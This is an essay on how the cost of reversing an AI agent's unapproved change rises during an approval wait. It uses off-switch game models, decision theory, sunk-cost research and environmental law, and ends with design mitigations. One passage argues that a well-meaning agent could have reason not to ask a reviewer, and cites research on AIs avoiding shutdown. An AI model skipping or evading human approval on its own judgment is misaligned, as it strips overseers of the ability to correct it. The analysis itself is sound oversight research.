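When a reviewer rejects a pending change, the company can undo it or leave it in place and accept the harm. Soon after the agent acts, undoing the change usually costs less. Later it may cost more than the mistake, so a manager who would have ordered a rollback on the first day might keep the change on the tenth. To work out when this happens, we need to add up the costs of correcting later work, losing backups and missing cancellation deadlines.

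### A formula for the undo cost

The undo cost after a wait of t days is

C(t) = F + k × D(t) + P(t)

- **F** is the fixed cost, the work an undo takes even if the refusal comes at once.
- **D(t)** is the number of dependents after t days, and **k** is the average cost of correcting one of them.
- **P(t)** is the total of all charges whose deadlines have passed by day t. It includes cancellation fees and the extra work of undoing a change without a backup.

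F stays the same throughout the wait, while D(t) depends on activity and P(t) mostly on the calendar.

Let L be the harm the company suffers if it leaves an unwanted change in place, excluding delay costs. De facto commitment begins when the undo cost, C(t), reaches L. From then on, a refusal no longer changes the outcome, because undoing the change would cost at least as much as the harm it removes.

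Adding the terms is a simplification, since they can affect each other. For example, correcting a dependent may take longer once the backup is gone, and on npm a single new dependent can end the owner's right to remove a package. The formula is still good enough to show how undo costs that look harmless separately can add up.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has moved a group of customers to a new discount code in a live database and placed an order with a supplier. It then asks a manager to confirm both. All the figures are invented:

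- Restoring the old codes takes €200 of staff time.
- Each day, four more invoices or reports use the new codes, and correcting each one costs €50. Dependents therefore add €200 a day.
- The supplier accepts free cancellations through day 2. From day 3, cancelling costs €2,000.
- The backup expires on day 7. From then on, staff have to rebuild the old codes by hand, which adds €3,000.
- If the changes are wrong and stay in place, the harm L is €3,000.

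| Day of refusal | Fixed cost | Dependents | Cancellation | Lost backup | C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €200 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €200 |
| 2 | €200 | €400 | €0 | €0 | €600 |
| 3 | €200 | €600 | €2,000 | €0 | €2,800 |
| 4 | €200 | €800 | €2,000 | €0 | €3,000 |
| 7 | €200 | €1,400 | €2,000 | €3,000 | €6,600 |

On day 2, the company can spend €600 to undo the changes and avoid €3,000 of harm. On day 3, undoing them would still save €200, but on day 4 it would save nothing, so commitment begins. By day 7, undoing the changes costs more than twice as much as leaving them in place.

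No single mechanism would have committed the company so early. With dependents alone, C(t) would reach €3,000 on day 14. With the two deadlines alone, it would be €2,200 from day 3 and €5,200 from day 7, so commitment would begin on day 7. If the database team watches the backup and the accounts team watches the invoices, each could reasonably report that the manager has at least a week to answer, which is three days too long.

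The missed cancellation deadline accounts for two-thirds of the undo cost on day 4, but the date also depends on how fast the dependents accumulate:

| Cost added by dependents each day | Commitment begins |
|---|---|
| €0 | Day 7 |
| €100 | Day 7 |
| €200 | Day 4 |
| €400 | Day 3 |
| €1,400 | Day 2 |

Doubling the daily cost from €200 to €400 brings commitment forward by one day, and halving it to €100 delays commitment by three days. Between the deadlines, the date depends on activity. Commitment would begin before the first deadline only if dependents added seven times as much each day as in the original example.

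When the company becomes committed also depends on the size of the harm. If L were €10,000, the company would not be committed until day 24, after both deadlines had passed and dependents had added €4,800 to the cost of undoing the change. Missing a deadline can be enough to make a small mistake not worth undoing, but a serious one is worth undoing until a great deal of later work depends on it.

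### When the harm changes during the wait

L should include only the harm that an undo would still prevent. If the new discount code applies to a sale that ends on Friday, most of the harm has happened by Thursday, and undoing the change can't remove it. If L fell by €300 a day in the example, it would be €2,100 on day 3, less than that day's undo cost of €2,800, so commitment would begin a day earlier.

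Perhaps more often, L rises. An invoice with the wrong discount costs €50 to correct, but leaving it wrong also loses the company money or leads the customer to complain. If each new dependent adds as much to L as to C(t), dependents don't change the date of commitment. L and C(t) both rise by €200 a day, and commitment begins on day 7, as it would with deadlines alone. More dependents bring commitment closer only if they cost more to correct than to leave alone.

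New information can also reverse a commitment. Suppose the company learns on day 10 that a tax return will use the new codes, which raises the avoidable harm to €10,000. Undoing the change that day costs €7,200, so it becomes worthwhile again.

### Refusing only part of the change

The calculation so far treats the records and the order as a single change, but the manager may be able to refuse one and keep the other. Suppose wrong records would cause €2,500 of harm, an unwanted order would cause €500, and the order doesn't depend on the records. The fixed cost, the dependents and the backup all apply only to the records.

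From day 3, cancelling the order would cost €2,000 to avoid €500 of harm, so the company should keep it. Restoring the records is still worthwhile on day 6, when it costs €1,400. The company is therefore committed to the order from day 3 and to the records from day 7, but judged by the combined figures, it would be committed to both from day 4. If the agent asks for one answer to both, a manager who sees only the total on day 4 might wrongly conclude that it is too late to refuse either.

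### What the power to refuse is worth

A mathematical model from AI safety research helps to quantify the value of the manager's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can take an action without asking, propose it to a human and wait, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be for her. If it asks, she can allow the action, which gives her a value U, or switch the robot off, which gives her zero. A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and refuses it otherwise, so asking is never worse for the robot than acting alone or switching itself off. If U could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better.

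*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a numerical example by Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, or 8 more than booking without asking.

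Now suppose Rob has already booked the room when it asks, and cancelling costs c. Alice will refuse only if the booking is worth less than −c to her. The gain from asking is then (40 − c)²/200, which is 8 when cancelling is free, 2 when it costs 20, and zero when it costs 40. A cost of 20 is half of what it takes to eliminate the gain, but it removes three-quarters of it, because a higher cost makes refusals both rarer and less useful.

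The same change applies to any pending change. Let u be the value of leaving the change in place, compared with never having made it. In the original game, asking is worth E[max(u, 0)], the average of whichever is better for the human, u or zero. With an undo cost, a refusal leaves the company at −C(t), so asking is worth

E[max(u, −C(t))]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at zero "without loss of generality", which is fair because only differences in value matter. If undoing always cost €600, we could measure everything from −€600 and the result would still hold. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives switching off its own expected value, which could be negative. A constant undo cost is therefore easy to include, but here the cost changes between the agent's request and the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a single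 decision and left decisions that unfold over time to later work.

For the company in the example, assume that the agent's changes are right with a probability of 80% and would then be worth €1,000. With a probability of 20% they are wrong and would do €3,000 of harm. Leaving them in place without asking is worth 0.8 × €1,000 − 0.2 × €3,000 = €200 on average. The power to refuse is worth whatever the manager's answer adds to that:

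| Day of answer | C(t) | Average result with an answer | Worth of the power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €200 | €760 | €560 |
| 2 | €600 | €680 | €480 |
| 3 | €2,800 | €240 | €40 |
| 4 and later | €3,000 or more | €200 | €0 |

The last column is 0.2 × (L − C(t)) until it reaches zero. The value falls by €80 over the first two days of waiting and by €440 on the third. After day 4, the manager can still formally refuse, but the right to do so is worth nothing.

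The power to refuse keeps its value for longer when mistakes vary in size. Suppose a mistake is equally likely to do €1,000 or €5,000 of harm, and the manager can tell which. The average is still €3,000, but on day 4 she can let a small mistake stand and undo a large one, which saves €2,000. Her power to refuse is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €200 instead of nothing, and its value doesn't reach zero until day 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original game, where greater uncertainty about the value of an action gives the robot a stronger incentive to ask.

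### Reviewers who make mistakes

These figures assume that the manager always judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this assumption can fail with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off. They show that the robot's incentive to ask depends on how uncertain it is compared with how prone the human is to error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any distribution of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

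Even a rare error can matter when asking brings only a small gain. In another of Neth's examples, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. The booking is worth between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. If Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

Waiting for approval can put the company in a similar position. Suppose the manager is equally likely to err whether the changes are right or wrong, and staff undo the changes whenever she refuses them. On day 0, her answer is worth having if she errs less than about 37% of the time. On day 2, the limit is 27%. By day 3, it is 1.3%, which few reviewers can meet. The limit is so low because a mistaken refusal now costs €3,800, including €2,800 for the undo and the €1,000 that the changes would have earned.

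Even a manager who judges the changes correctly can give a harmful answer if she doesn't know the undo cost. In the original game, a rational human refuses any change with a negative value. With an undo cost, the manager should refuse only if the harm is greater than C(t). If she refuses every wrong change on day 7, the company pays €6,600 to remove €3,000 of harm. A fifth of changes are wrong, so her answers leave the company €720 worse off per change on average than if she had never replied.

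This could give a well-meaning agent a reason to avoid the manager's decision. If it knows that the backup has expired and expects her to refuse without knowing this, it serves her interests better by not asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a general version of this problem, in which the human and the AI have different information. It finds that the AI's best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Telling the manager the current undo cost might help, since more information never lowers the average payoff in that model, but limited communication can make the AI defer to the human less often. The paper assumes players always choose their best strategy, so it doesn't show how current agents behave.

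### Why free information can be expensive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a well-known theorem by the British statistician I. J. Good. He proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already proved this in a note he never published, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

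Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, explains the proof as a comparison between two calculations. Someone who chooses now works out the average value of each option and picks the highest. Someone who learns the answer first picks the best option for each possible answer, and the value of learning is the average of those results. In symbols, where e is a possible answer and f is an option,

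Σₑ P(e) × max EU(f | e) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality always holds because the average of several maximums can't be lower than the maximum of the averages.

The company's options on day 0 show why:

| Option | Changes are right (80%) | Changes are wrong (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in place | €1,000 | −€3,000 | €200 |
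| Undo on day 0 | −€200 | −€200 | −€200 |
| Learn first, then pick the better option | €1,000 | −€200 | €760 |

The best the company can do without asking is €200. An immediate answer raises this to €760, so the power to refuse is worth €560 on day 0.

Good's theorem requires, among other conditions, that the decision maker maximize expected utility and be certain of updating correctly on the evidence. Neth doubts that AI agents will always meet either condition. But even if both hold, the theorem's conclusion can fail here because the information isn't cost-free. Neth defines learning as cost-free if it changes neither the available options nor how much the decision maker values the outcomes. A three-day wait doesn't change how the company values the outcomes, but it does change the options. On day 0, the company could undo the changes for €200. When the answer arrives on day 3, the cheapest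 undo costs €2,800.

In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, but a plot summary that reveals the villain would spoil it, so she is better off choosing without reading the summary. Her loss would come from the knowledge itself, whereas in an approval wait, learning the manager's answer does no harm and the loss comes from the time it takes to get it.

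We can treat the rise in undo cost as the price of waiting for an answer. The company pays it only if the answer is no, so the average price is 0.2 × (C(t) − C(0)), or €80 for a two-day wait, €520 for three days and €560 for four. The four-day price equals what an immediate answer would have been worth. The price stops rising after day 4 because, from then on, leaving a wrong change in place costs the company no more than undoing it.

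In this example, waiting for an answer is never worse than leaving the changes in place without one, but it can be worse than undoing them immediately. Suppose the chance that the changes are wrong is 40% instead of 20%. Undoing them on day 0 costs €200. Waiting three days for the manager's answer gives an average result of 0.6 × €1,000 − 0.4 × €2,800 = −€520. On average, waiting would leave the company €320 worse off than undoing the changes on day 0, even though it would learn for certain whether they were right.

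The table shows how likely a mistake has to be for an immediate undo to beat waiting for the answer:

| Wait for the answer | Undo at once if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|
| No wait | Never |
| 1 day | 86% |
| 2 days | 75% |
| 3 days | 32% |
| 4 days or more | 30% |

Waiting is reasonable if the agent is fairly sure of its work, but not if it has serious doubts. The undo cost jumps between days 2 and 3 because the supplier's cancellation deadline passes. The company loses the €1,000 if the agent immediately undoes changes that were right, and the table already counts this loss. Reverting before a deadline is even more attractive if the agent can cheaply reapply the changes after an approval.

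### Keeping options open before learning

In the 1970s, economists studied a related problem, a government's decision whether to develop a natural area. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, argued that an irreversible choice calls for more caution if better information is coming. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, call this the irreversibility effect. In their summary, it is best to hold back, even when waiting has a cost, if the investment can't be reversed, its benefits are uncertain and the investor may learn more later. The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the size of the investment.

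For example, suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam. If the valley has little ecological value, the dam brings a net gain of €6 million. If it is home to rare species, the dam brings a net loss of €4 million. The two cases are equally likely, so building now is worth €1 million on average. A one-year survey would show which case is true, but the delay would cost €1 million in lost income if the government then built the dam. With the survey, the government would build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × €5 million = €2.5 million on average, which is more than building now.

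The gain comes entirely from the survey. Without it, the government would know no more in a year than it does today, and a dam built then would be worth nothing on average. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, likewise explains that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. Waiting for a reviewer who knows no more than the agent also gains nothing, and the undo cost rises in the meantime.

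Economists measure this gain in more than one way. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value, the term from environmental economics, is the value of learning if the valley stays intact. In the example, it is €2.5 million, the difference between waiting with a survey and waiting without one. Studies of business investment instead use option value, the net value of preserving the valley when learning is possible. Here it is €1.5 million, after subtracting what the government would have earned by building now. Option value is the right figure to compare with a pending change because it accounts for what the company would otherwise do.

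Waiting has a different effect once an agent has acted. In the dam example, the valley stays intact during the wait, so the government keeps both options. An agent that makes a change and then asks for approval is more like a government that closes the dam and commissions the survey while the valley fills with water. The government gets the information before the damage is complete, but reversing the decision costs more every day. On this reading, the argument supports asking before making the change, but gives little support for a long wait afterwards.

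In the original example, the chance of a mistake is 20%. If the agent makes the changes only after approval, the average result is 0.8 × €1,000 = €800, minus the cost of the delay. If it acts first, the average is €680 when the answer takes two days and €200 when it takes four or more. Acting first is therefore better only if the delay would cost more than €120 on average over two days, or more than €600 over four. For a routine update to customer codes, a two-day delay might cost close to €120, but an estimate of more than €600 for four days would be hard to justify.

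### Limits of the irreversibility effect

Later economists questioned how far the effect extends when an investor can choose any amount instead of all or nothing. In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a sufficient condition for the effect, and argued that it fails when the first decision directly influences later benefits. Freixas and Laffont in 1984, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich in 2000, proposed conditions they considered both necessary and sufficient. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some conclusions about option value must be changed when development can be any size.

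Narain and colleagues argue that these limits are weaker than they appear. They show that the supposedly necessary conditions are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. Freixas and Laffont had used one numerical example against the effect, but a slight change to the benefits brought it back. Fisher, one of Narain's colleagues on the paper, also co-wrote the 1974 article, so he was partly defending his own result, but that doesn't affect whether the counterexamples are valid.

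They accept two real exceptions. One involves unusually shaped benefits that they consider unlikely in practice. The other involves a person who divides her wealth between spending and saving before learning what return her savings will earn. Saving more now leaves her with more choices, but if she strongly prefers steady spending, knowing she can plan better later makes her save less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise finds that the effect fails when people are reluctant to trade spending in one period for spending in another.

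Most approval decisions are probably closer to the standard case, in which a company adds up its gains and losses over time. A small firm that can't survive one bad month might be an exception. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect also holds if information is worth more when the decision maker has more flexibility. The discount-code example meets this condition because the manager's answer is worth €560 when an undo costs €200 and nothing when it costs €3,000.

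Doing more is sometimes the more flexible choice. Narain and colleagues describe a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, buying few machines leaves the firm more room to adjust. If they can't, the firm needs more machines to be able to raise output later. Similarly, an agent that reserves two refundable hotel rooms keeps more options open than one that reserves none, because both hotels might sell out before the manager answers. Once free cancellation ends, having no reservation may be more flexible.

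Narain and colleagues also discuss Jones and Ostroy's definition of flexibility as the set of later positions someone can reach from the present one without spending more than a given amount. In these terms, a pending change is fully reversible only for someone who can afford to reverse it. If the manager can spend up to €1,000 without further approval, she can restore the original records and cancel the order on day 2 for €600. On day 3 she would have to ask the finance director for €2,800, although undoing the changes would still save the company €200. If the director takes a day to reply, the undo cost will have reached €3,000.

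## How work already in place influences the person deciding

On day 2 of the discount-code example, undoing the changes costs €600 and prevents €3,000 of harm, so a manager who knows the changes are wrong should refuse. But by then the new codes are in use, the supplier has started on the order, and a colleague has spent an afternoon on the invoices. She may be reluctant to throw all that away. If her reluctance affects her decision as much as an extra cost of B euros would, she refuses only when the harm is greater than C(t) + B, so she is committed before C(t) reaches L. This happens on day 3 instead of day 4 if B is €200, and on day 2 if B is €2,400.

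### Sound reasons for keeping unfinished work

A sunk cost is one that no later decision can recover. It shouldn't affect the choice, because it is the same whichever option the person chooses. The costs of finishing the work and of undoing it should both count.

Suppose a company has spent €9,000 on having an agent convert 900 of its 1,000 product pages to a new layout, and finishing would cost another €1,000. The reviewer then learns that another layout would bring in €2,000 more than the first and cost €2,500 to install. Switching would also save the €1,000, so the company would be €500 better off. The €9,000 doesn't affect this comparison because it is already spent. But if the company first had to undo the converted pages for €800, it would be €300 better off finishing the first layout.

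The cost of undoing the work, C(t), tends to rise over time, so a long wait can give a reviewer a sound reason to accept work she would have refused on the first day. She isn't biased if she approves for that reason, but someone who sees only the late approval can't tell whether she did or was just reluctant to waste the €9,000 already spent.

### Experiments on sunk costs

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would still spend the last 10% of the budget. Other students read that the airline had spent nothing and that an employee wanted to use $1 million to develop such a plane. Only 10 of those 60 students would spend the money.

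A second version of the study is closer to a reviewer's situation, because a reviewer usually hasn't done the work herself. Students judged the same decision at another company, and 37 of 58 favored finishing the plane, while 2 of 37 favored starting it.

Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, tested whether time already spent has the same effect as money. They reran experiments from Soman (2001) on 821 American adults. In one scenario, participants imagined that they had already worked on a rocket engine for a competition, then learned that last year's winner had also designed one. They could finish the engine or switch to a solar-powered pump that needed the same further investment. Soman had found an effect only for money, but Petrov and colleagues found one for time as well.

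| Experiment | Earlier investment | Chose the project after investing | Chose it with nothing invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and Blumer, reader's own company | Money | 85.4% | 16.7% |
| Arkes and Blumer, another company | Money | 63.8% | 5.4% |
| Soman's original | Money | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Soman's original | Time | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| Petrov and colleagues | Money | 31.0% | 10.9% |
| Petrov and colleagues | Time | 34.5% | 7.1% |

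Time had less influence than money in another of the study's scenarios. When a theatre ticket had cost more money than a concert ticket, 48.2% chose the theatre although they were told to prefer the concert, compared with 13.3% when the theatre ticket had taken more time to get. The time in both scenarios was time people had put in themselves, unlike the days a finished change spends waiting for an answer.

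Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results on the sunk-cost effect with money. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project. At 0.44, the typical person with a sunk cost leans towards continuing more strongly than about two-thirds of people without one. Results varied widely between studies, and familiarity with economics did not significantly reduce the effect.

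In the plane scenario, the students who had already spent money were also close to finishing the project, and Boehne and Paese (2000) point out that either fact could explain their choice. Garland and Conlon (1998) separated the two in studies with bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. The project's degree of completion strongly influenced participants' willingness to invest, but they showed no typical sunk-cost effect. Garland and Conlon suggest that as a project advances, finishing it replaces the original goals. If so, an agent that keeps working while it waits for approval makes refusal less likely just by bringing the work closer to completion.

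The effect of money already spent is also hard to isolate, because changing that amount changes either the total budget or the amount left to spend. In the first plane comparison, both groups had about $1 million left to spend, but one would end up with a much more expensive plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran the new proposal again at $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. That made the total budgets similar, but the new project now needed ten times as much further spending as the old one, so the students' preference for the old project was partly sound.

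Sunk costs can also distort the estimate of L. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested said 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who hadn't. A reviewer with a similar bias would underestimate the harm a pending change is doing, and telling her the exact undo cost wouldn't correct that.

Personal responsibility may add to the effect, but the evidence conflicts. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, reported that business students who felt responsible for a decision put more money into it after it had failed than after it had succeeded. Białek and colleagues found no such escalation among 365 participants in 2021, and a replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022 had mixed results. So it is too early to assume that a manager who assigned the task will defend the result more than one who didn't.

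### Work done by colleagues and by the agent

Someone other than the reviewer did most of the work in a pending change. Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants and found that people also change their choices because of what others have invested. How close they were to the person who had invested made no difference.

Aversion to waste only partly explains why people persist with work already in place. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four experiments with 1,481 participants, in which another person's effort made people more likely to persist even when the result could serve a new purpose. In one experiment, it influenced them more than their own effort did. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* used a real task instead of imagined scenarios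 and again found more persistence after a partner's effort. Participants also persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decision. This result was not predicted and needs to be replicated, but it may matter for approval systems because many show the reviewer's name next to the decision.

It is less clear whether people feel the same way about an AI agent's effort. In similar experiments, people who knew that their partner was an algorithm did not persist longer because of its effort. However, *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment* (Szekely, Powell and colleagues, 2019) reports that people kept playing an increasingly boring two-player computer game for longer when their partner, a humanoid robot, seemed to be trying hard. An AI agent that edits a database in four minutes shows few signs of effort.

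A reviewer may be reluctant to refuse a pending change in shared state mainly because other people have built on it. Refusing it on the first day discards four minutes of the agent's work, but refusing it a week later also discards a colleague's report based on it. C(t) includes the hours needed to redo the report but not the hours already spent on it, though a considerate manager may count both.

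### Whether reluctance grows with the wait

Roth and colleagues compared studies by the time between the first payment and the later decision. For decisions about continuing a project, the effect was about one standard deviation larger with a long gap than with a short one, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.0. For decisions about using something already paid for, the effect was 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations smaller with a medium or long gap than with a short one.

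The best-known field experiment fits the second pattern. Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at $15, $13 or $8, chosen at random. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five. The study is weak evidence by itself, because it had only 54 buyers and the early difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test.

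A half-finished data migration that needs more money resembles the first kind of decision, so a long wait might make the reviewer more reluctant to refuse. A finished change already in use is closer to the second kind, so her reluctance might fade as she forgets what went into it. This compares different studies, most of which only asked people to imagine the delay, so the delay may not be what caused the difference. No published experiment appears to vary how long people wait before judging finished or partly executed AI work. Such an experiment would have to give every reviewer the same undo cost, because if that cost rose with the wait, a sound reason to approve would grow along with any bias.

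### Commitment before a decision in environmental law

US courts have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before deciding on it. If an agency starts work on the project too early, a court has to consider whether a later study could still change anything.

*Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) concerned a cargo port and causeway on Sears Island in Maine. The Sierra Club argued that the agencies' environmental study was inadequate and asked for work to stop until the court had ruled. The trial judge refused, and the federal appeals court for the First Circuit told him to reconsider. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that the harm includes the added risk to the environment when officials decide without a proper study. Ordering a new study afterwards may not remove that risk, because the agency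 and private companies may already have committed themselves, and it is easier to influence a decision before it is made than to change it later. He described this as the difficulty of stopping a "bureaucratic steam roller". A judge must still weigh the harm a halt would do before ordering one.

Breyer's argument combines C(t) and B. In an earlier case about offshore oil leases, *Massachusetts v. Watt* (1983), he described how oil companies and government agencies would start to plan around the leases, making the decision harder to undo over time. Those plans are dependents, and they raise the real cost of a reversal, C(t). The officials' unwillingness to reopen the question is a bias, B. Breyer relied on experience of how agencies behave and didn't measure either effect. Agencies also tend to want their own projects to go ahead, so the bias may be stronger in their officials than in a manager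 who checks an agent's work.

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit went further. Federal officials had signed an agreement to support the Makah tribe's plan to hunt whales before assessing its environmental effects. The court ordered a new assessment under conditions that would keep it free of the earlier commitment. The Acme version of the plane experiment suggests that such independence is hard to achieve, because even outsiders favored finishing what someone else had begun.

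From 1978 until April 2025, regulations from the White House Council on Environmental Quality barred agencies from committing resources before the final decision in ways that would prejudice the choice between alternatives. The council has withdrawn all its regulations under the Act, so any such limit now has to come from an agency's own procedures or from the courts. The Act itself still requires a full environmental study to list the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources that a project would involve. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must defer substantially to agencies on how thorough a study has to be. The ruling makes it harder to prove that a study was inadequate, which an argument like the Sierra Club's depends on, but the case wasn't about early commitment and did not overturn *Marsh*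 or *Metcalf*.

### What a reviewer gains from seeing the result

Work already in place can also help a reviewer judge a change. A plan to "consolidate the discount codes" may look fine until the reviewer sees in the finished version that a customer pays a tenth of the normal price.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gives this view some support. It studied people using AI agents as everyday assistants, who could take part in the planning, the execution or both. Taking part in the execution helped more consistently, because users could correct invalid actions and stop risky ones, such as choosing an itinerary that conflicted with the task. Too much involvement could be undesirable when the agent's plan was already good. The paper suggests that an agent might first produce a plan along with its results, to reduce the need for people to step in. But human oversight did not consistently improve outcomes,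 and the study compared stages of involvement rather than lengths of wait.

We can estimate how long that advantage would last in the discount-code example. Suppose the manager misjudges 20% of plans but only 10% of finished changes, and staff undo whatever she refuses. Reviewing the plan gives an average result of €520, before any delay cost. Reviewing the live changes gives €608 if she answers at once, €556 after one day and €504 after two. Her better judgment makes up for the undo cost for about a day and a half, or longer if delay is expensive. On day 3, after the supplier's deadline, the average falls to −€68. She judges better because she can see the result, and she can sometimes see it without the changes going live.

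A visible change may also get a faster answer. If an agent puts a wrong price on a shop's front page, customers will probably complain within hours and the manager will look at the request. A wrong tax code in the same database might go unnoticed until the accountant prepares the annual return. Less obvious mistakes therefore wait longer, so more work can come to depend on them.

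## Ways to keep undoing cheap during the wait

The undo cost of the discount-code changes had three parts: a fixed cost, the cost of correcting dependents, and the charges for missed deadlines. Developers can lower each part before the agent asks for approval, but doing so usually makes approval slower or more complicated.

### Keeping changes private

A change that nobody else can use gains no dependents. Code already has branches for this. A database can have a shadow table, which holds the proposed values apart from the live ones. For the discount codes, it would work like this:

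1. The agent copies each customer's number and current code into a new table and adds the code it proposes.
2. The manager compares the two columns.
3. If she approves, a program writes the new codes into the live table, but only for customers whose live code still matches the copy. It lists the others for a person to check.
4. If she refuses, the program deletes the shadow table.

If the agent makes its changes in a copy, a refusal takes almost no work to carry out on any day, and an expired backup doesn't matter because the live data never changed. But customers keep their old codes until the manager answers, and the copy gets out of date. After a day there may be two customers to check by hand, and after a month two hundred, so a long wait adds work to approval instead of refusal.

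A simpler option is a dry run, in which the program goes through the task without writing anything and lists what it would do, such as changing 412 codes and emailing 37 customers. The list is only a prediction, because the data may change before the real run and some errors appear only when the program tries to write. An outside service might not offer a dry run.

A private change can still leak through the agent's memory. Cutting off an agent's context removes what it learned in that session, but not the notes it saved for later ones. If the agent notes that a group of customers now gets 20% off, and a customer-service agent shares that memory, a customer may hear about the discount before the manager does. Deleting the shadow table wouldn't delete the note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other records between tasks,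 finds that when such a system replaces a stored fact, it rarely re-examines the summaries and skills derived from the old one.

### Marking and locking live records

When a change has to be live before anyone can judge it, the agent can mark the affected records as awaiting approval, or lock them so that other programs can't use them. A mark works only if everyone who uses the records checks for it. The invoicing program might skip marked customers, but if a clerk copies the codes into a spreadsheet without the mark, people using the spreadsheet won't see it.

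A lock is more reliable, but it blocks other people's work, which is why Garcia-Molina and Salem split long database processes into short steps. In the discount-code example, an invoice that uses a wrong code costs €50 to correct. At a 20% chance of refusal, holding one invoice back saves an average of €10 (0.2 × €50). If each day's delay to an invoice costs €2, the lock saves money only if the answer comes in less than five days.

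Locks also need an expiry time, because an agent that crashes might never release them. But if a lock expires before the manager answers, the invoicing program starts using the new codes without anyone having decided that it should. As with any timeout, someone has to choose in advance what happens when a lock expires.

### Leaving steps with short deadlines until last

The agent in the example changed the codes and placed the order, then asked about both. If it had asked before placing the order, there would have been no cancellation charge. With only the codes to undo and €2,500 of harm at stake, the company would be committed on day 7, when the backup expires, or on day 12 if the backup were pinned.

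A developer or the agent can list the undo deadline of each step. Steps that nobody can undo, or whose deadline is shorter than the likely wait, go after the approval. Among the steps that must come before it, those with the shortest deadlines go last. Suppose an agent works for ten hours before asking a manager for approval, and one step is a booking with 48 hours of free cancellation. If the agent books first, the manager has 38 hours left to cancel for free when the request arrives, compared with all 48 if it books last.

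An agent can't always choose the order of its steps. It can't invite guests before it knows the venue, and a hotel may sell out while it waits. In that case, it can pay more for a booking it can cancel. If a non-refundable room costs €150 and a refundable one €170, a 20% chance of refusal means an average loss of €30 on the non-refundable room, which is more than the extra €20 for the refundable one.

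### Putting the deadline in the request

Reviewers are more likely to answer in time if they know the deadline. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the relevant data sources and the potential consequences. For a pending change, the consequences should include the cost of undoing it and the date when that cost next goes up. If the agent made changes on a Monday, it could tell the reviewer that undoing them costs €600 until the end of Wednesday and €2,800 from Thursday, and explain what will happen if nobody answers.

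This costs almost nothing, and in the example an answer on day 2 instead of day 3 is worth €440 on average.

Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should calculate the deadline. AWS gives a similar rule for rating an action's risk, because hostile text the agent has read could influence a model's rating. A model can also be wrong, as Replit's agent was about the deleted database. The software should send an update if the deadline moves, for example because someone has published a package that depends on the agent's.

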